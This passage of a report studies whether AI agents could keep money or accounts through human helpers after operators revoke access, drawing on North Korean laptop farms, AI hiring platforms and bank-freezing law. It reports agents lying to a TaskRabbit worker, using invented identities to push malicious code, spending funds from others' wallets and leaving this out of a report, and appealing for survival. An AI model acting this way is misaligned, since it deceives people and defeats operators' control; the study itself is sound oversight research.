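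Better forgery detection would make the first two kinds of identity harder to use, but it wouldn't stop a real person from showing a genuine passport and then letting somebody else use the account.

### North Korean workers under American names

The best-documented use of lent and stolen identities is North Korea's scheme to place its IT workers in remote jobs at Western companies. Sanctions bar the country from the US labour market and banking system, so the workers, many of them in China, pose as Americans. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) refers to thousands of such workers and estimates that their government receives 85% to 90% of what they earn.

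The scheme depends on helpers in the United States. An employer hires someone it has met only by video and posts a laptop to the address it was given. A helper at that address keeps the laptop running and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the employer sees a computer in Tennessee or Arizona. Wages go to an account in the United States, and most of the money then goes overseas. Investigators call a home that hosts these laptops a laptop farm. The security company CrowdStrike describes the problems these farms solve as "physical, financial, and legal" (quoted in Help Net Security, *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries*, 2026). An AI agent without a body, a bank account or a passport has the same problems.

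Some helpers lent their own names. The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three men, one of them a serving soldier, who let workers abroad use their names to write false CVs, take jobs and open bank accounts. The men also helped the workers pass video interviews, fingerprinting and drug tests. The department says that two of them went to the drug tests in person and that all three knew the workers were abroad.

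Employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries, and the three men received at least $59,347 of that between them, or about 5%. The court's forfeiture orders come to $1,285,067, roughly what the employers paid. Audricus Phagnasay earned at least $3,450 and must forfeit $681,926. He is in a similar position to the mule in Florêncio and Herley's example, who owed the bank money he had already sent to the thief.

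According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, Minh Vong of Maryland attended a job interview himself in March 2023 and showed the chief executive of a Virginia company his own driver's licence and US passport. The company hired him and put him on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, and a man in Shenyang, China, did the work with Vong's login. The identity check correctly established Vong's name and citizenship. He lied about who would do the job and, in his CV, about having a degree and 16 years of experience.

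Other helpers worked with stolen identities, often on a larger scale. Christina Chapman kept more than 90 computers at her home in Arizona, with notes recording the company and identity linked to each, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv ran a website where workers could buy or rent identities. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* reports that he managed as many as 871.

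The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a case that combined stolen identities with companies like Lantern. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang set up shell companies whose bank accounts received millions of dollars from employers. Kejia Wang also supervised at least five other helpers. In June 2025 the authorities announced that they had seized 29 accounts used in the scheme, which held only tens of thousands of dollars.

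Matthew Knoot received laptops in Nashville addressed to "Andrew M.", a real man whose identity the conspirators had stolen. Most or all of the wages were reported to the tax authorities as Andrew M.'s income, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. The announcement also covers Erick Prince, whose company supplied "certified" workers to employers although he knew they were abroad and using false names.

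| Helper | Names used | Employers affected | Money earned by the scheme | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Travis, with Phagnasay and Jason Salazar | Their own | Number not given | About $1.28 million | 12 months (Travis) |
| Minh Vong | His own | At least 13 | More than $970,000 | 15 months |
| Christina Chapman | 68 stolen identities | 309 in the US, 2 international | More than $17 million | 102 months |
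| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 80 stolen identities | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Up to 871 identities | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | 60 months |
| Matthew Knoot | "Andrew M." | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | 18 months |
| Erick Prince | False and stolen identities | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | 18 months |

The helpers usually kept a small part of the money. Knoot received $15,100, about 6% of the wages, while the Wangs and four other helpers shared nearly $700,000, about 14% of the revenue. In Knoot's case, employers also spent over $500,000 checking and repairing their systems, twice what they had paid the workers.

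### More helpers with fewer computers

In October, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people and the seizure of about 187 devices from more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. Prosecutors allege that the defendants earned about $3 million from more than 70 companies. The charges came from Ohio, and the department did not tell Greig whether they were connected with the Texas searches (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*).

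The Texas seizures averaged fewer than five devices per home, compared with more than 90 laptops at Chapman's, which fits the FBI's observation that the workers now spread their computers over more farms so that one search does less damage. The workers also hire freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, to do whole jobs for a fraction of the salary. A North Korean using an American name may then collect the salary while a Nigerian programmer, unaware of the North Korean's involvement, does the work.

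Nobody knows how many such jobs exist. Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* reports that CrowdStrike identified an average of two new cases a day in September 2026, and that the company's head of counter-adversary operations thought these were likely a small fraction of the total. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expected the disruption from the Texas searches to be short-lived.

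The FBI advises employers to combine many weak signs throughout a worker's employment, because no single sign is reliable and many honest remote workers show some of them. For example, suppose 20 of a company's 10,000 applicants are fraudulent, and a test flags 18 of them and 2% of the honest applicants. It will flag about 200 honest people, so only about 8% of those it flags will be fraudulent. Employers who reject everyone whose name is on a list of known false applicants may also turn away people like Andrew M., whose identity was stolen.

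### What a dismissal leaves in place

Suppose Paul has lent his name to a worker abroad, who uses it to hold four jobs. If one of the four employers finds out, it cancels the worker's login, as an operator does with a misbehaving agent.

| What the worker was using | Who controls it | After one employer dismisses "Paul" |
|---|---|---|
| Login to the employer's systems | The employer | Stops working |
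| The employer's laptop | The employer owns it, but Paul has it | Can no longer reach the employer's systems, but is still at Paul's home |
| Wages already paid | Paul, through his bank | In Paul's account or already abroad |
| Paul's name and documents | Paul and the offices that issued the documents | Still valid |
| The other three jobs | Three other employers | Continue |
| Paul's help | Paul | Available for the next application |

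Like the employer, an operator that revokes its agent's credentials ends only the access it issued. A helper the agent has enlisted keeps his name, bank account and any arrangements he has made with other companies for the agent.

Chapman's case involved 309 US companies and 68 identities, or about 4.5 employers per identity over the life of the scheme. These jobs did not all run at the same time, but when one company dismissed a worker, the same name would often have remained in use at another. Knoot's part ended when the FBI searched his home. A search can affect every job hosted at an address, and Chapman's notes identified the other companies. An employer acting alone has no such list and may not know that the other employers exist.

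Revoking a worker's access can also provoke threats. The FBI reports death threats against former managers and their families after companies fired these workers. According to a passage that Greig quotes, paid helpers have also made threats in person against companies that removed the workers' accounts. The workers had lost their access, but they could still pay someone to go to the companies' offices.

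North Korean workers are a weaker comparison for an AI agent when it comes to money. If one employer dismisses a worker, salaries from other employers can still pay the helpers, and a government organises the whole effort. An agent that has lost its operator's funds would need either another income to pay helpers or people willing to help for free. Such people exist, since some respondents in the Ipsos survey had moved money purely as a favour.

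## AI agents that have hired or enlisted people

AI agents have found people online, told them what to do and paid them. Whether an agent could have kept anything through such a person depends on who had the idea, who paid, whose name the result was in, and what would have been left if the operator had cancelled everything it had issued to the agent.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In 2023 OpenAI described a safety test in which its model GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with odd jobs, and told him that it was not a robot. The story attracted more attention than the testers, a group then called ARC Evals and now called METR, had expected. The longer transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much of the episode people had arranged.

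The researchers told GPT-4 in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep software out. 2Captcha would solve them for a fee, but opening an account there required solving a CAPTCHA, so the researchers instructed the model to hire a human to open the account and share the login. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a mailbox, a phone number, a false name (Mary Brown) and a debit card with a $250 balance.

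GPT-4 had no browser at the time, so a researcher carried out its commands and typed back what appeared on the screen. The model wrote the task description, offered $20 and chose a worker. He asked whether to register with his own email address or one from "Mary". The model sent him an address and a password, and 16 minutes after his first greeting he reported that the account was ready.

When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating the puzzle to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced this proposal with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, who solved the puzzle from a screenshot. When a second puzzle followed, he asked, with a laughing reaction, whether he was talking to a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one, and told him it had a vision impairment. He solved the second puzzle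 too, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model had given him five stars and a 10% tip. The researcher ended the test there, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

ARC Evals researchers suggested that GPT-4 hire someone, though nobody suggested that it lie to the worker. The group let people help the model when it got stuck on something minor, to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach. In a later series of tests, its staff intervened only to get around the model's refusals. The transcript is good evidence that a 2023 model could direct and deceive a worker, but no evidence that it would have thought of hiring one.

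The worker's question about the email address mattered more for control of the 2Captcha account than his famous question about the robot. Websites commonly let whoever controls the registered mailbox set a new password. The researchers had supplied the mailbox, so they could probably have taken over the account without asking the worker for anything. If GPT-4 had told him to use his own address, only he could have reset the password, and the researchers would have had to ask him for the account.

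If the researchers had wanted to cut the agent off, the order of their steps would also have mattered. Changing the mailbox password first, then using the mailbox to reset the passwords of other accounts, would have worked much better than starting by deleting the mailbox. After a deletion, the 2Captcha account would still have existed, the agent would still have known its password, and the researchers would have lost their easiest way of taking it over.

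The worker may also have had some control over the 2Captcha account. He knew the password because he had typed it in. GPT-4 had also told him to verify the email address, which normally means opening a message in the mailbox. ARC Evals removed the passwords from the transcript, so it is unclear whether he could read the mailbox. If he could, he might have been able to reset the account's password, although he had little reason to want an empty account.

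### The staff of Andon Market

Andon Labs told Luna, an AI agent, to open a shop and make a profit, and Luna hired people for lasting jobs at the shop, Andon Market. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by telephone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked. It said that mentioning this in a job listing would confuse candidates and deter good ones.

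Andon Labs also uses agents to hire staff for its cafés. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how a lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. One café, in Sweden, passed an inspection by the country's labour authorities.

An agent that can hire people cannot necessarily dismiss them. In *On Running a Real Business*, written soon after the shop opened, Luna claimed that it could technically fire an employee. But in the first dismissal, which Andon Labs reported in September 2026, Luna made a recommendation that people at the company reviewed and carried out. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal after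 Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. The worker's contract was with Andon Labs, so the company could dismiss the worker, and could also have kept the worker on after switching Luna off.

An incident in June gives some idea of what a shop would be like in the hours after revocation. John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The shop still had staff and stock, but the employee on duty could not accept cash, a card or a mobile payment because nobody had authorised the staff to take money. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and their mugs arrived broken.

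Luna's mistakes could also have made Andon Labs' money hard to recover. Luna tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with Yelp's country menu. If it had sent him a deposit, Andon Labs would have had to pursue a small debt in a country where it did no business.

Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and gives Luna's title as "Owner", although Luna had told a reporter that Andon Labs Inc. owned it entirely. Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, but PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* points out that the law required a human notary, and Andon Labs was the party that signed. The title "Owner" may still have legal effects. A supplier who reads it on the website has good reason to believe that Luna is authorised to place orders, and that belief could last after Andon Labs had cancelled Luna's card.

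Published reports do not appear to identify who opened the shop's bank account. The holder is most likely Andon Labs, which owns the shop. If so, Andon Labs could remove Luna's access and keep the balance. If an employee had opened the account for convenience, the company would have had to ask that employee for the money.

Andon Labs would not need Luna's cooperation to revoke what it had issued at Andon Market. In another of the company's experiments, Fortune staff tested a purchasing agent called Vendo, and one of them asked it to terminate itself and return control to a human. Lichtenberg reports that it refused. A stranger's request is a poor reason for an agent to shut down, and the refusal did not protect Vendo from Andon Labs, which could still cancel what it had issued.

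### What people and software ask for on RentAHuman

Andon Labs knew whom its agent had hired, but on an open marketplace an agent can reach strangers its operator has never heard of. RentAHuman.ai opened in February 2026 as a place for AI agents to hire people, and within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. The platform holds payments in escrow until the work is complete.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 task offers that were publicly visible on 20 February. A single offer can seek hundreds of workers, and the 303 offers had places for 12,049 in total. The median price was $25 per worker. Both researchers read every offer independently, compared their judgements and sorted the suspicious ones into six classes of abuse. The last column of the table below adds what a worker who accepted the example offer might hold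 afterwards.

| Class of abuse | Offers | Example | What the worker might hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Open email accounts for $12 to $15 each | An account that someone else will use |
| Posing as another person | 4 | Attend job interviews under someone else's profile for $60 an hour | Access to the employer's systems, if hired |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | Photograph a glacier, with location data, for $10 | Nothing the poster needs again |
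| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1 | The worker's own profile, as before |
| Help with login codes | 1 | Assist with one-time passcodes for $60 | Nothing, unless the code opens an account |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Register with a cryptocurrency exchange and pass its identity check for $3 to $5 | An exchange account in the worker's name |

Most of these tasks would leave nothing an agent could use later. The 13 offers for account fraud and referral fraud, about 4% of the sample, asked people to open accounts. In referral fraud, the poster wants the exchange's bonus for bringing in a customer and has no obvious use for the account, so the worker would probably keep it.

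Of the eight account-fraud offers, the one closest to the resources that concern an operator promised $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. The price was at least ten times that of an email account, as one would expect if passing an identity check is the scarce part of the service. Mehta and Deshkumar regard the offer as textbook recruitment of money mules. A worker who accepted would pass the check as herself and then hand over the login, as some respondents in the Ipsos survey had done for payment. If an agent had posted the offer, revocation would not close her account, and she might be liable for it herself. Mehta and Deshkumar do not report that an AI agent posted this offer or that anyone delivered an account.

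### Programmatic offers and autonomous agents

Of the 303 offers, 204 came through RentAHuman's website, 52 through its API and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. Mehta and Deshkumar call the 99 API and MCP offers, 33% of the total, "programmatic", meaning that they came through channels built for software, regardless of who wrote them.

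Programmatic posting is not necessarily autonomous. A person can write a short script that posts offers through the API, and a person may approve each step when an AI model posts through MCP. Software can also operate an ordinary web browser, so the share of offers posted automatically is at least 33%. The share that AI agents thought of by themselves could be higher or lower than 33%, and it cannot be determined from the data.

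The researchers looked for further signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Among all programmatic offers, 42% of consecutive posts were less than a minute apart, compared with 17% on the website. A few offers asked workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which suggests that nobody read the offers before posting them. This evidence makes it unlikely that a person typed the offers from some accounts, but a simple script would leave much the same traces as an agent pursuing a plan.

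Account names don't reliably show whether an agent or a person was behind an offer, because posters can change them. The account with the 28-second gaps appeared as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". An account called "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body", and one called "Clawdia" asked for someone to meet a man in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Either request could have been an agent's idea or that of an owner who thought it would be funny. Workers could not have told from the listing, because the platform recorded the poster as human in 300 of the 303 offers, including all 99 programmatic ones.

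Few of the offers led to a hire. Mehta and Deshkumar's breakdown by channel implies that workers filled 0.8% of the places, and only 0.3% of those advertised through MCP. Elsewhere the researchers give 295 filled places, which would be 2.4% of 12,049. Nine offers, mostly campaigns for social media followers, accounted for 194 of the 295. Low numbers are common on new marketplaces, but some posters may also have received work without accepting the worker's application. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as it required and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application and never paid. Posters had marked 37 offers as completed, and 35 of these had no worker on record, so other applicants may also have worked without pay.

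The sample covers the first two weeks or so after the platform's launch, and 57% of the offers date from the first five days. The programmatic share fell from roughly 39% in those five days to 24% afterwards. Many people who try a new service in its first week are curious or joking, so the later figure is probably a better guide to ordinary use. A sample from the end of 2026 might look different.

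Customers on ordinary freelance sites have made similar requests for years. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found around 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating accounts or solving CAPTCHAs. RentAHuman made it easier for software to place such requests, but the demand for them and the people willing to take them on already existed.

### What seven simple rules caught

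Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether the platform could have spotted suspicious offers with simple software. They wrote seven rules that look for features such as words about creating accounts, shared passwords, requests to continue on WhatsApp or Telegram, and many openings at very low pay. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 offers. The researchers judged 51 of these abusive and one harmless.

These rules are particularly useful for catching offers from AI agents because they depend on what an offer requests, so the platform does not have to work out whether a person, a script or an agent wrote it. The rule about moving the conversation off the platform flagged 18 offers, all correctly, and honest customers seldom lose much by staying on it.

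One false alarm in 52 probably overstates how well the rules would work on new offers. The researchers tested the rules on the same 303 offers they had already read, and did not count false alarms about obvious tests or spam. They also reclassified two borderline offers as abuse after the rules had flagged them. An agent whose offer failed the screen could easily reword it and try again.

The study's figures also conflict. The six classes contain 35 offers, but the study reports 51 correct hits for its rules. It reports 34 correct hits for the rule about many low-paid places, but the classes in which any offer sought more than one worker contain only 30 offers in total.

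The measure of agreement between the two readers has a similar problem. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement that two people reached with the agreement they would have reached by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of offers on which they agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The two readers disagreed about 24 of the 303 offers, so *p*ₒ is about 0.92. If each of them labelled about 17% of the offers as abusive, then *p*ₑ is 0.17² + 0.83², or about 0.72, and κ comes to about 0.72. Mehta and Deshkumar report 0.86. A value of 0.72 would still mean substantial agreement, and none of these conflicts affects the existence of the $150 offer. They are a reason to treat the study as a collection of real examples with approximate counts.

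### False identities and a software maintainer

In July 2026 an agent approached a stranger on its own initiative while AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, was testing how well AI models could solve cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of 122 runs, AISI found that an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions it counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without some of its safeguards against misuse, took the other two.

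In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by getting malicious code into an open-source project, software whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The agent created an account on GitHub, which hosts many such projects, and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving its code. The maintainer noticed that the code was malicious and refused.

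According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, AISI considered this the clearest real-world sign so far of risks from AI autonomy and deception without specific prompting. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a more cautious passage from the institute's technical paper, which leaves open how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Mistaking a live website for part of an exercise is different from knowingly deceiving a stranger, but the maintainer would have received the same messages in either case.

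The invented identities served some of the same purposes as mule recruiters' supposed colleagues. But the agent was pressing the maintainer for a decision. It did not ask him to receive money, open an account or keep anything for it, so he was never an intermediary. When he refused, the agent had nothing of his to use.

If he had agreed, the malicious code would have become part of the project, and people who installed the software would have copied it to their own computers. Those copies would have remained even if AISI had cancelled every credential it had given the agent. Somebody would have had to find the code, delete it from the project and warn the users. Such code may also open a way into the computers it reaches, which would give an agent a resource in other people's names without their agreement.

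The agent did obtain one thing outside its operator's name, a GitHub account registered to an invented person. AISI would have had to ask GitHub to close it. The agent invented people although nobody had told it to. But opening a GitHub account requires much less proof of identity than opening a bank account, so the case does not show that an agent could get past a bank's checks.

### Appeals for help and other people's accounts

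Some agents have openly asked strangers for help. In September 2026 KALW, a public radio station in San Francisco, received a story proposal from Driel, a freelance reporter with no earlier work to show because it was "an AI agent, days old". KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026) explains that Driel came from iLands, a platform where agents have their own email addresses, do small jobs to earn tokens, and become dormant when the tokens run out. In August the AI researcher Toby Ord had publicly asked whether other people were also receiving emails from agents that claimed they might die soon without help.

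The agents were apparently not running out of tokens. KALW's reporter concluded that faulty code had led them to believe they were. The platform had given them a reason to seek work, and they used every means they had to find it. They were looking for customers, so any payment would have gone from the person to the agent's account on iLands, where the platform could freeze it. No one who received an appeal is known to have held money or an account for an agent. The appeals are still relevant to revocation because an agent that can send email can ask for help when its funds run low.

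Agents have also used other people's accounts without enlisting anyone. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a training exercise in which one of OpenAI's internal models needed test currency for Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The currency has no monetary value. When the usual free sources failed, the model searched for wallets whose recovery phrases were publicly known, found 362 addresses and spent funds from one of them. It briefly considered whether this was ethical, decided that the funds were effectively abandoned, and left their origin out of its final report.

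Revoking access could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not issued the wallet and nobody could cancel the published recovery phrase. The wallet's holder could only have protected the funds by moving them before someone else did. The episode took place on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it 91 days later, on 25 September. If real money moved as fast as it did in the Lloyds study, an operator that took three months to notice a payment would usually find the account empty.

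Banks have also begun to see agents inside customers' accounts. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* summarises an Axios report in which unnamed sources at several US banks described agents that seemed to go beyond their users' instructions. Some banks have blocked outside agents, and others are trying to limit them to reading account information. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* notes that the reports do not establish that any money was lost.

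These accounts are in the names of the people who gave the agents their passwords, so those people can lock an agent out by changing the password. However, some of the agents had reportedly contacted the banks' call centres without specific permission. If a call centre identifies customers by their date of birth and recent payments, it could accept the same answers from an agent after the password had changed, so the customer would also need to warn the bank.

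### The record to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no published report appears to have confirmed a case in which a person held money or accounts for an AI agent against its operator's wishes. The closest cases each lack at least one of these elements.

| Case | Who had the idea | Who paid | In whose name the result stood | What would have survived revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and TaskRabbit | The researchers | The researchers | An email address that the researchers supplied | The 2Captcha account, until they took it over |
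| Andon Market | Andon Labs wanted a shop; Luna chose the staff | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | The lease and the jobs, which Andon Labs can end |
| The $150 offer on RentAHuman | Unknown | The poster, if anyone | The worker | Any account that a worker had opened |
| AISI's test | The agent | Nobody | Invented people | The GitHub account, until GitHub closed it |
| Appeals from iLands agents | The agents, to earn the platform's tokens | No payment known | No result known | Nothing known |
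| OpenAI's test currency | The agent | The wallet's holder | The wallet's holder | The transaction and the public recovery phrase |

A confirmed case would need an agent that came up with the idea itself, a person who agreed to hold something for it, and an operator who objected, all in the same episode. In the episodes where a person could have ended up holding something for an agent, the idea came from people or its source is unknown. Nobody agreed to hold anything in the episodes where the idea was clearly the agent's.

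Two later sources do not fill the gap. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reviews incidents known by October 2026, including an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government website that June. In these incidents, agents entered computer systems and tried to deceive people. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (November 2026) covers an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry with an agent called Cass, and mentions "borrowed identities" among its lessons. That phrase alone does not show that anyone kept money or an account for Cass after its operator objected.

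Researchers had anticipated parts of this problem. METR's 2024 threat model of rogue replication considers how agents outside human control might earn money, obtain computing power and avoid being shut down. AISI's RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests, measures separate skills that such agents would need, including acquiring resources and copying themselves to new computers. Both concern what agents might become able to do, so neither adds to the record of actual cases.

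The lack of reported cases is fairly strong evidence against large and frequent losses, because a company that lost hundreds of thousands of dollars this way would probably investigate, and insurers, police or courts would hear of it. It is much weaker evidence against small cases. For example, the shop's agent could have sent $2,500 to a sign-maker and asked her to keep it for a later project unknown to the company. The company would see a payment to a supplier, her bank would see an ordinary customer with a new deposit, and she would see messages from a client who had always paid on time. Nobody could report the case without comparing what all three saw.

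## Freezing, recovering and prosecuting: reaching what another person holds

If an operator discovers that a sign-maker is keeping $2,500 of its money, it cannot take the money back itself. It has to give someone who can act on her account a reason to do so.

| Who | What they can do | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The holder | Return the money, spend it or ask her bank to block the account | Her own choice |
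| Her bank | Delay a payment, or block or close the account | Suspected crime, or the terms of her contract |
| The police | Ask the bank for a freeze, apply to a court for one or, in some countries, order one | Suspicion or belief, as that country's law defines it |
| A court | Freeze the account, order repayment or forfeit the money | Evidence from the police or from someone with a claim |

The operator is missing from the table because it can only report what happened, ask its own bank to recall the payment, or sue. Most freezing powers also depend on a suspected crime. If a company orders displays through an agent, switches the agent off and wants its deposit back, the police have no crime to investigate. They may have one if someone deceived the agent into paying, or if the holder dishonestly keeps money that she knows she must return.

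### Asking for a payment back

In a payment recall, the payer's bank asks the recipient's bank to return the money. The recipient's bank owes that money to its own customer, so returning it without her consent is risky. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* therefore advises fraud victims to request, along with the recall, a letter of indemnity, which is a promise to cover the recipient's bank's losses. If the sign-maker later proved that she had earned the $2,500, her bank could pay her and claim the sum under the indemnity.

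Citi's *Event of Fraud* advises customers to contact their bank within 24 to 48 hours and to call the payment "fraud" in writing, because banks won't act on "potential" fraud. This is good advice for a victim who is sure of the facts, but an operator reading its agent's messages on the first morning may not know whether the money went to a thief or an honest supplier. If it calls an honest sign-maker a fraudster to speed up the recall, the false accusation could lead her bank to close her account.

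### Three ways to block an account

Britain, the United States and Singapore have each given a different party the decision to block an account.

| | UK account freezing order | FBI recovery request | Singapore restriction order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose account | Anyone suspected of holding criminal money | The recipient of a fraudulent transfer | A likely victim who may pay a scammer |
| Who decides | A magistrates' court | The recipient's bank | A police officer |
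| Minimum sum | £1,000 | Thresholds exist, but the FBI gives no figures | None stated |
| Duration | Up to two years | No fixed period stated | 30 days, with up to five extensions |

**United Kingdom.** Under the sections of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 on *Freezing of bank and building society accounts*, an enforcement officer, such as a police officer, may apply for a freezing order if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that money in an account came from crime or that somebody intends to use it for crime. The court applies the same test under the section *Making of account freezing order*, and suspicion about part of the balance is enough. An order stops any holder, signatory or beneficiary from taking money out. Breaking it may lead to proceedings for contempt of court, according to Kingsley Napley's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to Account Freezing and Forfeiture*.

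Officers can apply for an account freezing order before an investigation has begun, according to Withers' *A guide to account freezing orders and account forfeiture orders*. If they later satisfy the court that the money is the proceeds of crime, the court can forfeit it. RPC's *How to challenge and respond to an HMRC account freezing order* describes the evidence required for a freezing order as modest, and says investigators find these orders quicker and easier to obtain than a High Court freezing order.

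Courts granted 670 account freezing orders in the two years to April 2019, according to Home Office figures cited by Dixon (2023) in *Account Freezing Orders*. In the same period they granted only 15 unexplained wealth orders, which are better known and require people to explain how they paid for property. The figures come from the earliest years of the power to freeze accounts and do not include how many of the frozen accounts belonged to innocent people.

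**United States.** The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, has had a Recovery Asset Team since 2018. The process for a transfer within the country has four steps:

1. The victim contacts their bank and files a complaint with IC3.
2. The team checks whether the complaint meets its criteria.
3. It sends the details to a contact at the recipient's bank and asks for a freeze.
4. The bank replies, and the team informs the local FBI office.

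If the money has gone abroad, the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* also sends the complaint to FinCEN. FinCEN (2026) then shares the details with the other country's financial intelligence unit and encourages the authorities there to stop and return the money under their own laws, but it cannot order them to. Recovery is most likely when the victim reports a transfer within 72 hours.

Small losses may not qualify for the international process. ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), written for American title insurers, listed a minimum of $50,000. The FBI mentions thresholds in its description of the process but gives no amounts. It urges victims to file a complaint however little they lost.

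The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) and its page on the domestic process give the results for 2025. Subtracting the domestic loss from the total gives the international loss.

| 2025 | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

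The average attempted theft was about $233,000 in domestic cases and about $1 million in international ones, so these results are a poor guide to what would happen to a shop's $2,500. The results also cover only the cases the team took up.

Freezing money is only the first step to getting it back. Between 20 January 2025 and mid-April 2026, FinCEN's programme helped stop $268.2 million and recover $157.3 million, or about 59% of that amount. If the same share of frozen money were recovered in the FBI's international cases, victims would get back about 30 cents of each stolen dollar (0.52 × 0.59 ≈ 0.31). This estimate is rough because the two sets of cases differ and some frozen money may still be returned.

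An official request can succeed where a private one fails. In August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a thief who impersonated their attorneys by email. The buyers told their own bank, and the real attorneys tried and failed to reach the recipient's bank. After the FBI asked for a freeze, the recipient's bank confirmed that the full amount was on hold.

Singapore's 2025 law deals with victims who insist on paying scammers. Police can issue a restriction order if they reasonably believe that a person will send money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one or borrow to benefit one, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). They may do so only after other attempts to convince the person have failed. The order goes to the country's seven major retail banks by default and blocks transfers, cash machine use and credit. The person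 can apply to the police for access to money to live on, and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final.

Barclays had to carry out Fiona Philipp's instructions to pay fraudsters, but police with this power could have stopped it.

The police seldom use the power. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs reported 12 orders by 15 February 2026 (*Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, 2026). Police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, two had expired after all five extensions, or about six months, and nine were still in effect. The law allows no further extension, even if the person still believes the scammer.

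A restriction order would be of little use to an operator. It protects individuals, so it would not cover a company whose agent kept sending money away, and it restricts the payer's account, not the receiving mule's. Singapore's police freeze mule accounts separately. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that police "recovered" S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026, about 24% of the S$410.6 million that victims lost in those six months. A footnote defines "recovered" as frozen in the accounts of scammers or mules, not returned to victims. The 24% is not directly comparable with the FBI's 58%, which covers only the cases the FBI accepted, because Singapore's figure covers all reported losses.

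The 2025 orders apply only to banks. In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, Sun (2025) acknowledged that scammers might move to e-wallets, remittance companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, but said the government would begin with banks. Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) proposes a second set of powers, including orders to limit services and disable accounts.

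### One sum in three accounts

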